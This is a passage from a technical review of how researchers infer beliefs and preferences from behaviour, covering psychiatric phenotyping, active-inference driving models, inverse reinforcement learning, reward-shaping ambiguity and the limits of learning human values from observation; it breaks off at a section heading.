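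The researchers estimated how steeply each person's preferences rose with the final number of points, a parameter similar to precision, and a general bias toward safe or risky options. They assumed that players knew the odds and their own scores exactly, but gave them one simplified belief, that any of the eight pairs of options could come next. (In fact no pair appeared twice in a game, but keeping track would have been hard.)

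Of the 35 players, 26 had a bias toward the safe option. One group of players had preferences that rose steeply near the threshold, while the other group seemed to want more points whether or not they would reach it. Overall, a smooth exponential curve described the players' goals much better than a curve that could represent a sharp threshold, even though the rules made every score below the threshold worthless.

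The researchers point out that players saw their score as a bar, not a number. Suppose a player in the last round needs 200 more points and can choose a safe option that offers 180 points with probability 0.6 or a risky one that offers 260 with probability 0.35. A player who knows the exact gap and cares only about reaching the threshold should take the risk. But if the player judges from the bar that there is a 60% chance that 180 points will be enough, the safe option has a 0.36 chance of success and is slightly better. A model that assumes perfect knowledge can explain this choice only by assigning the player some value for scores below the threshold.

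Real players did make such choices. In the roughly 1% of trials where only the risky option could reach the threshold, they took it just 75% of the time. Cuevas Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have "softened" people's goals to account for these choices, which would have favored the exponential curve. The finding that some players care little about the threshold is therefore open to doubt, at least until someone repeats the experiment with the score shown in plain numbers.

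### Impatience and pessimism in addiction

One way to address the problem is to estimate a belief along with preferences and precision. *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, another 2015 paper by Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, describes a task that makes this possible. A player is offered 9 to 35 pence and can accept or wait. Waiting may bring an offer of 80 pence, but the first offer may disappear. The researchers had earlier fitted healthy people's choices with three parameters: precision, sensitivity to money, and the player's belief about the hazard rate, which is how the chance of losing the offer changes over time.

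A player may accept an offer early for several reasons. Suppose a player is offered 20 pence and has one chance to wait for 80 pence, and can still take the 20 if nothing changes. If losing the offer is twice as likely as getting the better one, waiting earns more on average. A player who thinks losing it is four times as likely will accept at once. A player who judges the odds correctly will also accept at once if 80 pence is worth only twice as much to them as 20. Changing the first offer helps to tell these players apart.

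The 2015 paper uses simulations to explore what addiction might look like in this task. Lowering precision made the simulated player accept earlier and at more variable times. Exaggerating the risk of losing the offer also made the player accept earlier, but did not make the timing as variable. Based on these simulations, Schwartenbeck and colleagues hypothesize that the first pattern may fit addiction and the second obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also predict that people with addictions will underestimate the risk, which would make them wait longer. If so, the two tendencies could cancel out, and a patient's average waiting time could look normal while both parameters were unusual.

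### Prediction without the right explanation

A phenotype can be useful even if it misdescribes a person's beliefs and preferences. If people with substance use disorders tend to have low emotion conflict scores, the scores can help identify the disorder whether they reflect mild dislike, a strong desire for points or doubts about the odds. The scores only have to be reliable and related to the diagnosis in the people a clinic will see. Choosing a treatment also requires predicting what happens when a person's beliefs or preferences change, and explanations that fit the same choices can lead to different predictions.

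Mehta and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on the patients from both Tulsa samples, training classifiers on four-fifths of them and testing on the rest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates in the two groups, which is 0.5 for guessing. Using age, sex and the two parameters from both visits, the best classifier separated 320 people who had only depression or anxiety from 51 who had only substance use disorders with a balanced accuracy of 0.71. Age and sex alone gave 0.47. Balanced accuracy was 0.69 for detecting any substance use disorder and 0.64 for telling patients with both kinds of disorder from those with one.

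These results are clearly better than chance, but modest. Suppose a classifier classifies 71% of each group correctly. It would flag about 36 of the 51 people with substance use disorders and wrongly flag about 93 of the 320 without them, so only 28% of the people it flagged would have a disorder. These results also come from predicting diagnoses that an interviewer had already made.

A reading test might have separated the groups as well as the emotion conflict parameter did. In the second sample, people with substance use disorders averaged 57 on the test, and people with depression or anxiety averaged 63. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a cutoff halfway between the two averages would separate the groups with a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. The difference in emotion conflict remained after the researchers adjusted for reading scores, so the parameter probably adds some information.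 But the published analysis compared the parameter only with age and sex, so it does not show how much the parameter would add to what a clinic can already measure easily.

*Computational phenotyping of brain-behavior dynamics underlying approach-avoidance conflict in major depressive disorder* used a drift-diffusion model and found parameters that helped to classify the diagnosis. It also found lower sensitivity to reward in depressed people, which is hard to reconcile with the Tulsa results. Someone who cares less about points should have a higher emotion conflict score, because it takes more points to make up for the same picture, yet the depressed and anxious groups in Tulsa scored lower. Differences between the tasks and samples may explain this, or the two sets of parameters may not measure what their names suggest.

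Sporrer, Melinscak and Bach (2026), in *Human approach-avoidance conflict behaviour relates to transdiagnostic psychiatric symptom dimensions*, linked behavior in such conflicts to symptoms that cut across diagnoses. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* found that two parameters, a person's baseline mood and the effect of feedback on it, were highly stable over two weeks. But parameter values are hard to compare between studies because, according to the paper, they depend on what else is in the model. To use a published cutoff, a clinic would therefore need the same task and model.

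There is much less evidence that these parameters predict how people will change over time. In the first Tulsa sample, neither parameter predicted changes in depression, anxiety or drug use over the following year. Higher emotion conflict predicted a larger increase in behavioral inhibition, a questionnaire measure of sensitivity to threat (p = 0.04), but the researchers tested many relationships, and this one did not replicate in the second sample. The second sample also showed some relationships that the first had not.

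These studies come closest to testing the prediction of relapse when they measure change in drug use, but they are poorly suited to detecting that change. The participants with substance use disorders came from recovery homes and were abstinent at the start. Only 83 of the 175 participants in the second sample returned after a year, and those who dropped out had reported more severe drug problems at the first visit.

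## Methods that estimate beliefs and preferences together

In the studies above, the instructions stated the odds, so researchers could assume that most of people's beliefs matched them. Drivers aren't told the odds that the car in front will brake, so a modeler has to infer both their beliefs about the world and their preferences from the same recordings. Separating the two requires a further assumption, and the methods in this section differ mainly in which assumption they use.

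### Following the car in front

*An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) used 1,254 drone recordings of cars on a highway in China. The recordings last 14 seconds on average, and in each one a car stays in its lane behind another car.

The modeled driver observes the distance to the car in front, the difference in the two cars' speeds, and how quickly the front car's image is growing relative to its size, which indicates how soon they would collide. The driver uses these observations to infer which of 20 hidden states the traffic is in, then plans up to three seconds ahead and picks one of 15 levels of acceleration or braking.

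The method estimates the driver's beliefs A and B and the preferences C, here a distribution over states, while keeping precision at 1. The model has 7,670 parameters, compared with six for the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that computes acceleration from speed and distance.

Wei and colleagues write that these parameters are fundamentally unidentifiable. Suppose a driver holds a steady speed 15 meters behind another car. The driver may want a gap of 15 meters, or may want 18 meters and expect the other car to pull away. The fit cannot distinguish these explanations. This is the ambiguity proved earlier for planning agents in general.

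Choosing wrongly between such explanations also causes practical problems. A simulated driver with badly mistaken beliefs about the world may fail to recognize its situation, and then crash or do nothing.

### A prior that favors accurate beliefs

The researchers' remedy is a prior that makes a set of world beliefs more probable the better it predicts the recorded traffic:

ln P(A, B) = λ × E[ Σ ln P(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ] + constant

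Here oₜ is what the driver observes at time t, aₜ₋₁ is the driver's previous action, and hₜ₋₁ is everything the driver had seen and done before that. The sum is over a recording, and E is the average over recordings. Because the prior on preferences is flat, fitting means maximizing the log probability of the driver's actions plus λ times the log probability of the driver's observations.

When λ is zero, the estimates depend only on the driver's actions. When λ is very large, the traffic alone determines the estimated beliefs, and the preferences must account for whatever those beliefs don't explain about the driver's actions. When λ = 1, predicting an observation counts as much as predicting an action, as if the driver's own model had generated the traffic.

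The two-button example shows the effect of the weight. Suppose button a actually brings the good outcome 75% of the time and button b 25% of the time, a difference of 0.5. As before, Ben believes the difference is only 0.25 and has a preference gap of 4. A researcher knows Ben's precision and sees one outcome for each choice. The table shows the believed difference the researcher would infer from unlimited data.

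| Weight (λ) | Preference gap unknown | Preference gap known to be 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undetermined | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

If the preference gap is unknown, the researcher can fit Ben's choices equally well by assuming that his belief is perfectly accurate and lowering the gap to 2. Any positive weight therefore produces an estimate that describes Ada instead of Ben. The size of the weight matters only when the choices carry some information about beliefs, as they do when the gap is known. It then determines how far the estimate moves from Ben's actual belief toward the truth.

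Wei and colleagues tried weights of 0.2, 1 and 4 and chose 1, which gave the best balance between an accurate world model and accurate predictions of behavior. Neither criterion measures how accurate drivers' beliefs are. The researchers also had to penalize large variances in the driver's expected observations, because the ambiguity term in the expected free energy could otherwise make the fitted model overestimate how noisy those observations are.

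### What the car-following model learned

The researchers trained the model from 15 random starting points and compared it with the Intelligent Driver Model and two neural networks that imitate drivers directly. They tested all four on new cars from the same lanes and on 100 recordings from lanes in the opposite direction, where traffic was faster and less dense.

The active inference model predicted drivers' next accelerations better than the other three models in the same lanes. In the other lanes, it was more accurate than the Intelligent Driver Model and about as accurate as the neural networks. When the models controlled a simulated car through the same-lane recordings, all four typically stayed within 1.8 to 2.8 meters of the real car's position. The simpler neural network came closest, followed by the active inference model.

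The Intelligent Driver Model never hit the car in front, but the active inference model's collision rate in the same lanes varied widely between training runs and was 1% or less in the best ones. No model crashed in the other lanes.

The learned preferences were highest for a gap of 18 meters, with both cars at the same speed and the image of the car in front neither growing nor shrinking. Wei and colleagues note that real drivers tended to accelerate and brake little in such situations, and that the result fits a theory that drivers seek a manageable level of risk. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a model assumes that drivers predict traffic well, the inferred preferences will tend to favor the situations in which drivers settle. Drivers who overestimated the chance of sudden braking would keep a longer gap as a precaution, and their caution would appear in the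 model as a preference for long gaps. The 18-meter figure is also a composite, since the researchers fitted one set of parameters to all the drivers.

Another experiment separated the learned preferences from the learned beliefs. In a simulated crash, the model first braked correctly but then failed to register how quickly the car in front was looming, probably because the training data contained no crashes. The researchers kept the model's preferences but replaced its beliefs about the world with a simple physics model, which assumed that the car in front would hold its speed. The new version avoided every collision in the same scenarios, so the preferences were at least sensible enough to use with a different world model. But it also strayed far from the human driver's path more often than the original. The researchers attribute this to the physics model, which ignores random changes in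 the other car's speed. Preferences that had absorbed some of the drivers' false beliefs could have the same effect, and the new version also planned only 0.6 seconds ahead, so the experiment does not establish the cause.

### The same prior in inverse reinforcement learning

Several of the same researchers used the accuracy prior in the Bayesian IRL method mentioned earlier. Wei and colleagues tested different weights for the prior using a simulated expert who crosses a five-by-five grid to reach a reward in one corner. They recorded 100 journeys and estimated the expert's reward and beliefs about the world together. They expressed the reward as a probability distribution over squares, which should have put all the probability on the corner.

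| Method | Probability on the corner | Probability on the corner and the two squares next to it |
|---|---|---|
| World model fitted first, then the reward | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Both together, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Both together, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Both together, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

With the smallest weight, the fitted expert often expected to move diagonally, which the grid does not allow, and most of these impossible moves led toward the goal. The fitted model therefore accounted for part of the expert's success with optimistic beliefs. Fitting the world model first also produced impossible moves, but in no particular direction.

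The simulated expert understood the grid, so the prior was correct. If the expert had really believed in diagonal moves, a strong prior would have removed that belief from the estimate and shifted the estimated reward to compensate. Wei and colleagues leave the search for priors suited to biased demonstrators to future work.

A large weight also makes the estimated world model pessimistic about situations the expert never encountered. The recordings constrain the model only where the expert went. Elsewhere, the fitting procedure can make the expert's actions look better by predicting bad outcomes for the alternatives, so the method plans against something close to the worst case. This pessimism comes from the fitting procedure and need not reflect anything the expert believes. It is still useful for a machine that has to imitate an expert from limited data. On a standard benchmark with simulated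 walking, running and hopping robots, the two versions of the method outperformed earlier methods in six of nine settings, though the benchmark measures how well the imitator performs, not how accurately the method estimates the expert's beliefs.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* addressed the joint problem earlier, in 2016. It gave the agent's beliefs and the real dynamics separate parameters, but its experiments set the two equal. The observed transitions then inform both, which amounts to using the accuracy prior with a weight of 1. The experiments used a simulated navigation task with open ground and forest, and included no expert with false beliefs. Joint estimation improved the estimates most when there were few demonstrations, because the expert's choices gave information about unobserved moves.

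In *Prior preference learning from experts*, Shin and colleagues applied a related idea to active inference by learning an agent's prior preferences from expert demonstrations. They wanted to give an artificial agent a useful reward, which does not require inferring the expert's beliefs.

### Curiosity in a rat

Researchers can also separate beliefs from preferences by assuming a rule for how beliefs change. In *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, Konaka and Naoki (2023) did this for a rat that repeatedly chose between two options whose chances of reward changed from time to time. They call their method inverse free energy.

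The modeled rat holds a bell-shaped belief about each option, with mean μ and variance v, on a scale where the chance of a reward is f(μ) = 1/(1 + e^−μ). It expects this chance to drift, so before each trial the variance grows by a fixed amount σ². If the rat then chooses the option and sees the result r (1 for a reward, 0 for none), it updates its belief:

new μ = μ + α × (v + σ²) × ( r − f(μ) )

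1 / new v = 1 / (v + σ²) + f(μ) × ( 1 − f(μ) )

The second equation uses the new μ, and α is a learning rate. The rat moves its estimate for the chosen option toward what happened, by more when it is uncertain, and becomes more certain about that option. For the option it did not choose, μ stays the same and the variance keeps growing.

In Konaka and Naoki's model, the rat scores each option by the option's expected reward plus c times its information gain, and chooses by the softmax rule. The weight c, which represents the rat's curiosity, can drift from trial to trial and can be negative, which means the rat avoids information. They fixed the unit of preference by setting the value of a reward to 1.

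A particle filter with 100,000 particles estimates the rat's curiosity. Each particle is a guess about the rat's curiosity, its beliefs about the two options, its confidence in those beliefs, and the values of α, σ² and precision. On every trial, the filter makes a small random change to each particle's curiosity, updates its beliefs by the equations above, and gives more weight to particles that made the rat's actual choice more probable. A second pass runs backward through the data so that later choices can improve the estimates for earlier trials.

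In this scheme, once α, σ² and the starting point are set, the rat's choices and rewards completely determine its beliefs, and only curiosity can change unpredictably. If the learning rule is wrong, the fit compensates by distorting the estimate of curiosity.

Konaka and Naoki applied the method to 390 choices from a published rat experiment and found that estimated curiosity was negative on almost every trial. Simulated rats with no curiosity rarely produced such a low average estimate (p < 0.01). The estimate rose toward zero when the chances of reward suddenly changed, which they interpret as the rat becoming more willing to explore.

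The rat may not have avoided information as such. It usually knew most about the option it had been choosing, so a habit of repeating its choices would look like a dislike of uncertainty, and the model has no term for habit.

The fitted learning rule also updates too slowly for the value of σ², which implies that the rat thought an option's chance of reward could easily drift from 50% to 10% or 90% within ten trials. After one reward from an option it had been choosing regularly, a roughly Bayesian learner with that view would raise its estimate from 50% to about 65%, but the modeled rat, with its fitted α of 0.058, raises it to about 51%. Konaka and Naoki allowed α to vary only between 0.04 and 0.06, a range that had worked on artificial data, so fitting the model to the rat's choices could change α very little.

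### A rival that fits the same choices

Konaka and Naoki also considered a model in which curiosity is constant and the desire for reward, d, changes over time. The two models score an option as follows:

varying curiosity: expected reward + c × information gain

varying desire: d × expected reward + information gain

When they fitted the second model, d sometimes fell close to zero after the chances of reward changed. They rejected the model because they considered it unnatural for a starved rat to stop wanting food. They did not claim that it fit the choices worse, and they argued that likelihood helps little in choosing among such models, because a parameter that can change on every trial can make almost any of them fit.

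If precision is free to vary as well, the two models are the same model whenever curiosity is positive. Writing ΔR and ΔI for the differences in expected reward and information gain between the options, the log odds in the first model are

γ × ( ΔR + c ΔI ) = γc × ( (1/c) ΔR + ΔI )

The right-hand side is the second model with a desire of 1/c and a precision of γc. Suppose precision stays at 4 while curiosity rises from 0.5 to 2. The second model gives the same choice probabilities if the desire for reward falls from 2 to 0.5 while precision rises from 2 to 8. A hungry rat that no longer seems to care about food can therefore be described equally well as one that has become extremely curious.

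This equivalence fails when curiosity is negative, because γc would also have to be negative, and the agent would then favor whichever option scored worse. With positive precision, an agent in the second model always values information. It can imitate a steady dislike of information only if its desire for reward jumps from trial to trial to compensate. The rat's estimated curiosity was negative most of the time, so its choices might have favored one model if the comparison had penalized such jumps. The argument from hunger does not use this evidence.

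### Inferring beliefs when the reward is known

An observer who knows what someone wants can work out what they believe, then use those beliefs to infer what they want in other situations. An experimenter who knows Ben's precision and preference gap can calculate from his choices that his believed difference is 0.25. If the same two buttons later bring different prizes and his log odds fall from 1 to 0.5, his preference gap for the new prizes must be 2.

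Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, extended this idea to tasks with many steps. Their agent plans with the earlier equations for π, Q and V, but may be wrong about how its actions affect the world. They search for a world model that makes the agent's actions probable in training tasks with known rewards, and they penalize violations of the equation that links Q to the rewards and the world model.

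A single training task is not enough to identify an agent's beliefs, because a world model in which every action leads straight to the target can explain anything the agent does. Using several tasks with different targets rules this model out, because the same beliefs have to explain the agent's behavior in all of them. A second measure is to assume that the agent expects each action to have an outcome that some real action could produce, as if it had confused the controls. Both measures improved the estimates in simulations, although the second helps only when the agent's beliefs are fairly close to the truth.

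Reddy and colleagues then used the learned beliefs to infer unknown rewards from the behavior of simulated agents with badly mistaken beliefs. Standard IRL, which assumes the agent understands the world, did poorly. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues write that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

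In another test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, each a separate task. According to the method's estimates, people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A software assistant then calculated where each command would have taken the craft in the slower game and steered it there in the real one. Players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

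The assistant's success does not prove that the players had false beliefs. It reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would also help someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly. Even without help, players leaned toward agreeing that they understood the game's physics (4.58 out of 7). Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because planning is hard. The method would give the same answer in all of these cases because it can only attribute poor choices to mistaken beliefs.

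These results depend on the assumed reward being correct. If some players had enjoyed flying around more than landing, the method would have incorrectly inferred beliefs that made their detours look like attempts to land.

Competitive sports are a good source of rewards that an observer can safely assume. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that assigns a server a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The study used where players aimed their serves at each score to estimate how they thought serve direction affected their chances. This also required assumptions about the form of these beliefs. Because the assumed reward covers only the current game, a player who was saving energy for a later game or hiding a favorite serve would seem to misjudge the odds.

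*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) applies the same principle to experiments in which people judged which of two cages a sample came from. It assumes that the reward for a correct answer is known and estimates each person's belief from their choices. If someone always picks the cage they consider more likely, their choices reveal only whether their belief is above or below one-half. But people who sometimes pick the other cage through random error do so less often as they become more confident, so the frequency of these errors indicates how strong their belief is. The paper shows that, given enough data, the choices of people who make such errors can identify their beliefs within its model.

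### Limiting what the agent can be wrong about

If no reward is known, the modeler can still describe the agent's beliefs and preferences with only a few numbers each. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) assumes that an agent understands the structure of its task but may be wrong about the values of the task's parameters, and that it acts almost optimally given the values it believes.

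In one example, a simulated animal forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a colored light gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. The animal gains 1 for food and 0.2 for resting between the boxes, and it loses 0.3 for pushing the button that opens a box and 0.2 for each step of travel. The animal overestimates how quickly food appears and disappears. For example, it believes that if the first box is empty, food will appear there with probability 0.2 per time step, but the true probability is 0.15.

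An observer sees the lights, the movements and the rewards, but not the animal's beliefs about what is in the boxes. The method alternates between inferring what the animal probably believed at each moment, given the current parameter values, and adjusting those values to make the animal's actions and changes of belief more probable. After 5,000 time steps, it recovered the rates, the costs and the reliability of the lights quite accurately.

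The proof that any world model can fit any behavior does not apply here, because it needs a reward that can take a different value for every state and action. This animal has only three unknown rewards and costs, and the same three values must explain its actions at every level of confidence about the boxes. Errors about beliefs and rewards could still partly offset each other. The fit made the animal somewhat too optimistic about finding food and set its cost for pushing the button too high, and the two errors largely canceled out in its behavior. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce such errors.

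A real animal may not share the experimenter's view of the task. It may think that food in one box makes food in the other less likely, or that waiting brings food. The method can detect such a belief only if the modeler has included it among the possibilities. Otherwise the method will attribute the resulting behavior to other parameters, perhaps to a strong aversion to travel. The observer must also know what the animal saw. Wu and colleagues assume that the animal's uncertainty comes mainly from the unreliable lights rather than from noise in its senses.

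### When the observer cannot see what the agent saw

Sensory noise can change how people act, and it is hard to avoid in studies of movement. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that requires only a record of someone's movements, not of what they perceived or the commands they sent to their muscles. At each moment, the method keeps a probability distribution over what the person might believe about their position, uses it to predict the next movement, and updates the distribution with the movement that occurred.

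Their most relevant test is a simulated room with a light on one side. The agent has to reach a target away from the light, and it perceives its own position less accurately the farther it is from the light:

perceived position = true position + σ × (distance from the light) × random noise

An agent might detour to the light to find out its own position before heading for the target. An agent that simply likes the light, modeled by adding a cost of c × (distance from the light)² at every step, makes a similar detour.

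Straub and colleagues simulated 100 journeys by an agent with noisy vision (σ = 0.2) and no liking for the light (c = 0). Their method's estimates of both parameters were close to the true values. A standard method with no model of perception also found the target, but its estimates explained the detour as a preference for that side of the room. In four other simulated tasks, including arm reaching and pole balancing, the new method's median error was between 11% and 41% of the true parameter value. The standard method's was between 93% and 382%.

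The two explanations can be separated here because they predict different paths. An agent with poor vision steers less accurately in the dark, so its paths scatter more there, whereas an agent that likes the light has a reason to stay near it even when it knows exactly where it is. To use these differences, the method needs the correct mathematical form for the noise, the movements and the costs. It also assumes that the agent's belief is roughly a bell curve. Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results when this assumption fails, as it does for someone who thinks they are in one of two quite different places.

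The light test also assumes that the agent knows how noisy its vision is, because the parameter σ represents both the actual noise and the noise the agent believes is there. A person with good eyesight who did not trust it would visit the light for information they did not need. Their steady movements would suggest a low σ, so the main explanation left for the detour would be that they like the light. Distinguishing that person from someone who does enjoy the light would require another parameter for how noisy people think their vision is, but Straub and colleagues warn that identifiability problems become more likely with more parameters.

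### How much a wrong or uncertain belief model matters

More recently, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) estimates rewards from comparisons when the learner must calculate beliefs about hidden states from an imperfect world model. It proves that, with high probability, the error in the estimated reward stays below a bound made up of three separate terms, so the effect of inaccurate beliefs can be measured. Such a bound is reassuring when the world model is nearly right, but much less so when the person's beliefs are far from those the learner has calculated.

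*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) estimates utilities, beliefs and a sensitivity parameter much like precision from the same choices, and includes an application to large language models. In principle, including gambles with known odds among the options identifies both the sensitivity and the utilities, because such gambles do not depend on the decision-maker's own beliefs. Whether the other choices identify the beliefs depends on the exact set of options, and the sets used in the application do not identify them. The paper finds that, at realistic sample sizes, including the gambles does little to improve even the utility estimates.

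## The limits of inferring rewards from behavior, and what they mean for teaching AI human values

Even if an observer knew exactly what an agent believes about the world, the agent's behavior would not be enough to determine what it wants. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, pointed out the most extreme case. If an agent always takes the best available action, any reward that is the same everywhere, such as zero, explains whatever it does, because every action is then equally good.

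Ng and Russell responded by looking for the reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. But real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes mistaken, so they may not clearly beat the alternatives under any sensible reward. Rawat and Rust describe how this objection led later researchers to probabilistic rules such as softmax. A softmax agent whose reward was always zero would choose at random, so any regular pattern in its choices rules out that reward, though a large ambiguity remains.

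### Potential shaping

Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and define a new reward:

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ(s) − δ Σ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′)

The agent now receives the potential of each state when it acts there, but that potential was already subtracted, on average, from its reward one step earlier. In the planning equations given earlier, this raises the value Q of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so a softmax agent's choices stay the same. Ng and colleagues named this change potential-based reward shaping in 1999.

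Kang presents a theorem that no other ambiguity exists for a softmax agent whose world model and discount factor the observer knows. The result goes back to Magnac and Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues. If two rewards lead to the same choices, then in each state the two sets of Q values can differ only by a constant. Calling that constant Φ(s) and substituting it into the equation for Q gives the formula above. In a problem the size of the maze, the observer must work out 32 rewards from 24 choice probabilities, so one number per state remains undetermined.

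The earlier example of the student who studies 62% of the time shows how much this freedom allows. This time the observer knows that the student correctly expects a good job with probability 0.8 after studying and 0.3 after resting. The discount factor is still 0.9, and a bad job is still worth 0.

| Value of a good job | Reward for studying | Reward for resting | Studies now | Would study if studying guaranteed a good job |
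|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4 | 0 | 62% | 91% |
| 0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 62% | 62% |
| 20 | −11.2 | −2.7 | 62% | 98% |

Giving the good job a potential of −10 turns the top row into the middle row, and a potential of +10 turns it into the bottom row. So even an observer who knows the student's beliefs perfectly can't tell whether the student is working to get the job or doesn't care about it.

### When the ambiguity matters

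For many questions about the same task, the answer is the same whichever row is true. In all three, always studying earns a total of 3.2 and always resting earns 2.7. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that every reward that fits the choices gives the same difference in value between any two plans. A researcher can therefore use the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities as a stand-in for the reward. For the student, this gives −0.47 for studying, −0.97 for resting and 0 for the jobs. The stand-in also correctly predicts what the agent would do if some of its options disappeared.

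It fails when the consequences of actions change, as the last column of the table shows, or when the discount factor changes. If the students cared less about the future, with a discount factor of 0.5, they would study 18%, 62% and 3% of the time, in the order of the table. Watching the student both before and after the guarantee would distinguish the three explanations. Cao and colleagues proved that behavior in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

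Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot. One imitation method learned a reward that depended on the details of how the robot's body moved, and when the researchers disabled two of the legs, the robot failed completely. A second method, adversarial IRL, was designed to learn the reward and the potential separately, and its reward allowed the robot to develop a new crawling gait. Kang shows that this separation is guaranteed only under demanding conditions: the reward must depend on states alone, actions must have deterministic results, the states must be sufficiently connected, and the training must reach an exact equilibrium. If any one of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

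When economists fix the reward for one action in every state, they are choosing a potential. Kang calls this a normalization rather than a restriction, but a wrong choice can still lead to wrong predictions. Suppose an economist sets the rewards for resting and for both jobs at zero. The inferred reward for studying is then +0.5, which fits the student's choices perfectly, but the model predicts that a guaranteed job would change nothing.

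Assigning one action a reward of zero is more natural in some settings. In a 2026 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues modeled readers of serialized fiction, who can stop after any episode, and gave stopping a reward of zero. Van der Laan and colleagues show that researchers need only know the average reward in each state under some reference pattern of choices, not the reward for any single action. They could get that average from a separate data set that records rewards.

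More demonstrations improve the estimate of a reward, but they do not remove the ambiguity between rewards that produce the same behavior. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights can shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But they measure this error by how much it affects the fit, so a change in the weights that leaves behavior the same counts as no error.

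### People who discount inconsistently

All these results assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of δᵗ. Behavioral research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. In the version used here, the customer is called Hana and k is 1. She can buy the membership or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she later enjoys the results. Going home is worth 0.

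| | Buying | Exercising | Enjoying the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Ivo | 1 | −1 | 0 |

At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to Hana, so she leans toward buying. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

Ivo, a second customer added here for comparison, likes having a membership but gets nothing out of exercise. At the start, buying a membership and going home is worth 1 to him. Once he has bought it, exercising is worth −1. If both customers choose by the softmax rule with a precision of 1, and plan as though they will stick to their plans, each buys the membership 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time.

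Hana and Ivo need opposite advice. By the weights Hana uses at the start, she should follow through, since buying and going home is worth −1. For Ivo, following through is worth only 0.5, so he should buy the membership and go home. An assistant that saw only their behavior could not tell which of them to encourage. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent does not discount exponentially, its behavior generally fails to identify even the best course of action in the same environment. Potential shaping never creates this ambiguity for an exponential discounter.

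### The Occam's razor argument

The observer has so far known how the agent turns rewards into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They want to know whether a machine could learn human values by watching people who are irrational in unknown ways. Their argument has four premises:

1. A person's behavior comes from a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into behavior.
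2. Many combinations of planner and reward produce the same behavior.
3. Some absurd combinations are about as simple as any combination can be.
4. The combinations that people would consider reasonable are more complicated.

It follows that a machine that prefers the simplest explanation will not find a reasonable one.

The second premise needs almost no proof, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and still produces the observed behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine can already predict the person's behavior perfectly, so observing the person for longer would not help. They take from Everitt and colleagues the result that if the machine knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does on the person's behalf, its loss under some possible reward will be at least half the largest loss possible.

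Scientists often escape results like this by preferring simpler theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and consider three absurd explanations:

- The person wants nothing, and has a planner that always produces exactly this behavior.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
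- The person gets −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces someone's behavior is a million bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any planner and reward that explain the behavior into a program that reproduces it. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits. Each absurd explanation consists of the million-bit program plus a few instructions. If those also take 100 bits, the absurd explanations are at most 200 bits longer than the simplest possible explanation.

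A reasonable explanation of someone's behavior also has an opposite that predicts the same behavior. It reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The program for this explanation is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether a person who eats well and sees a doctor wants to be healthy, or wants to be ill and consistently acts against that goal.

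### How strong the premises are

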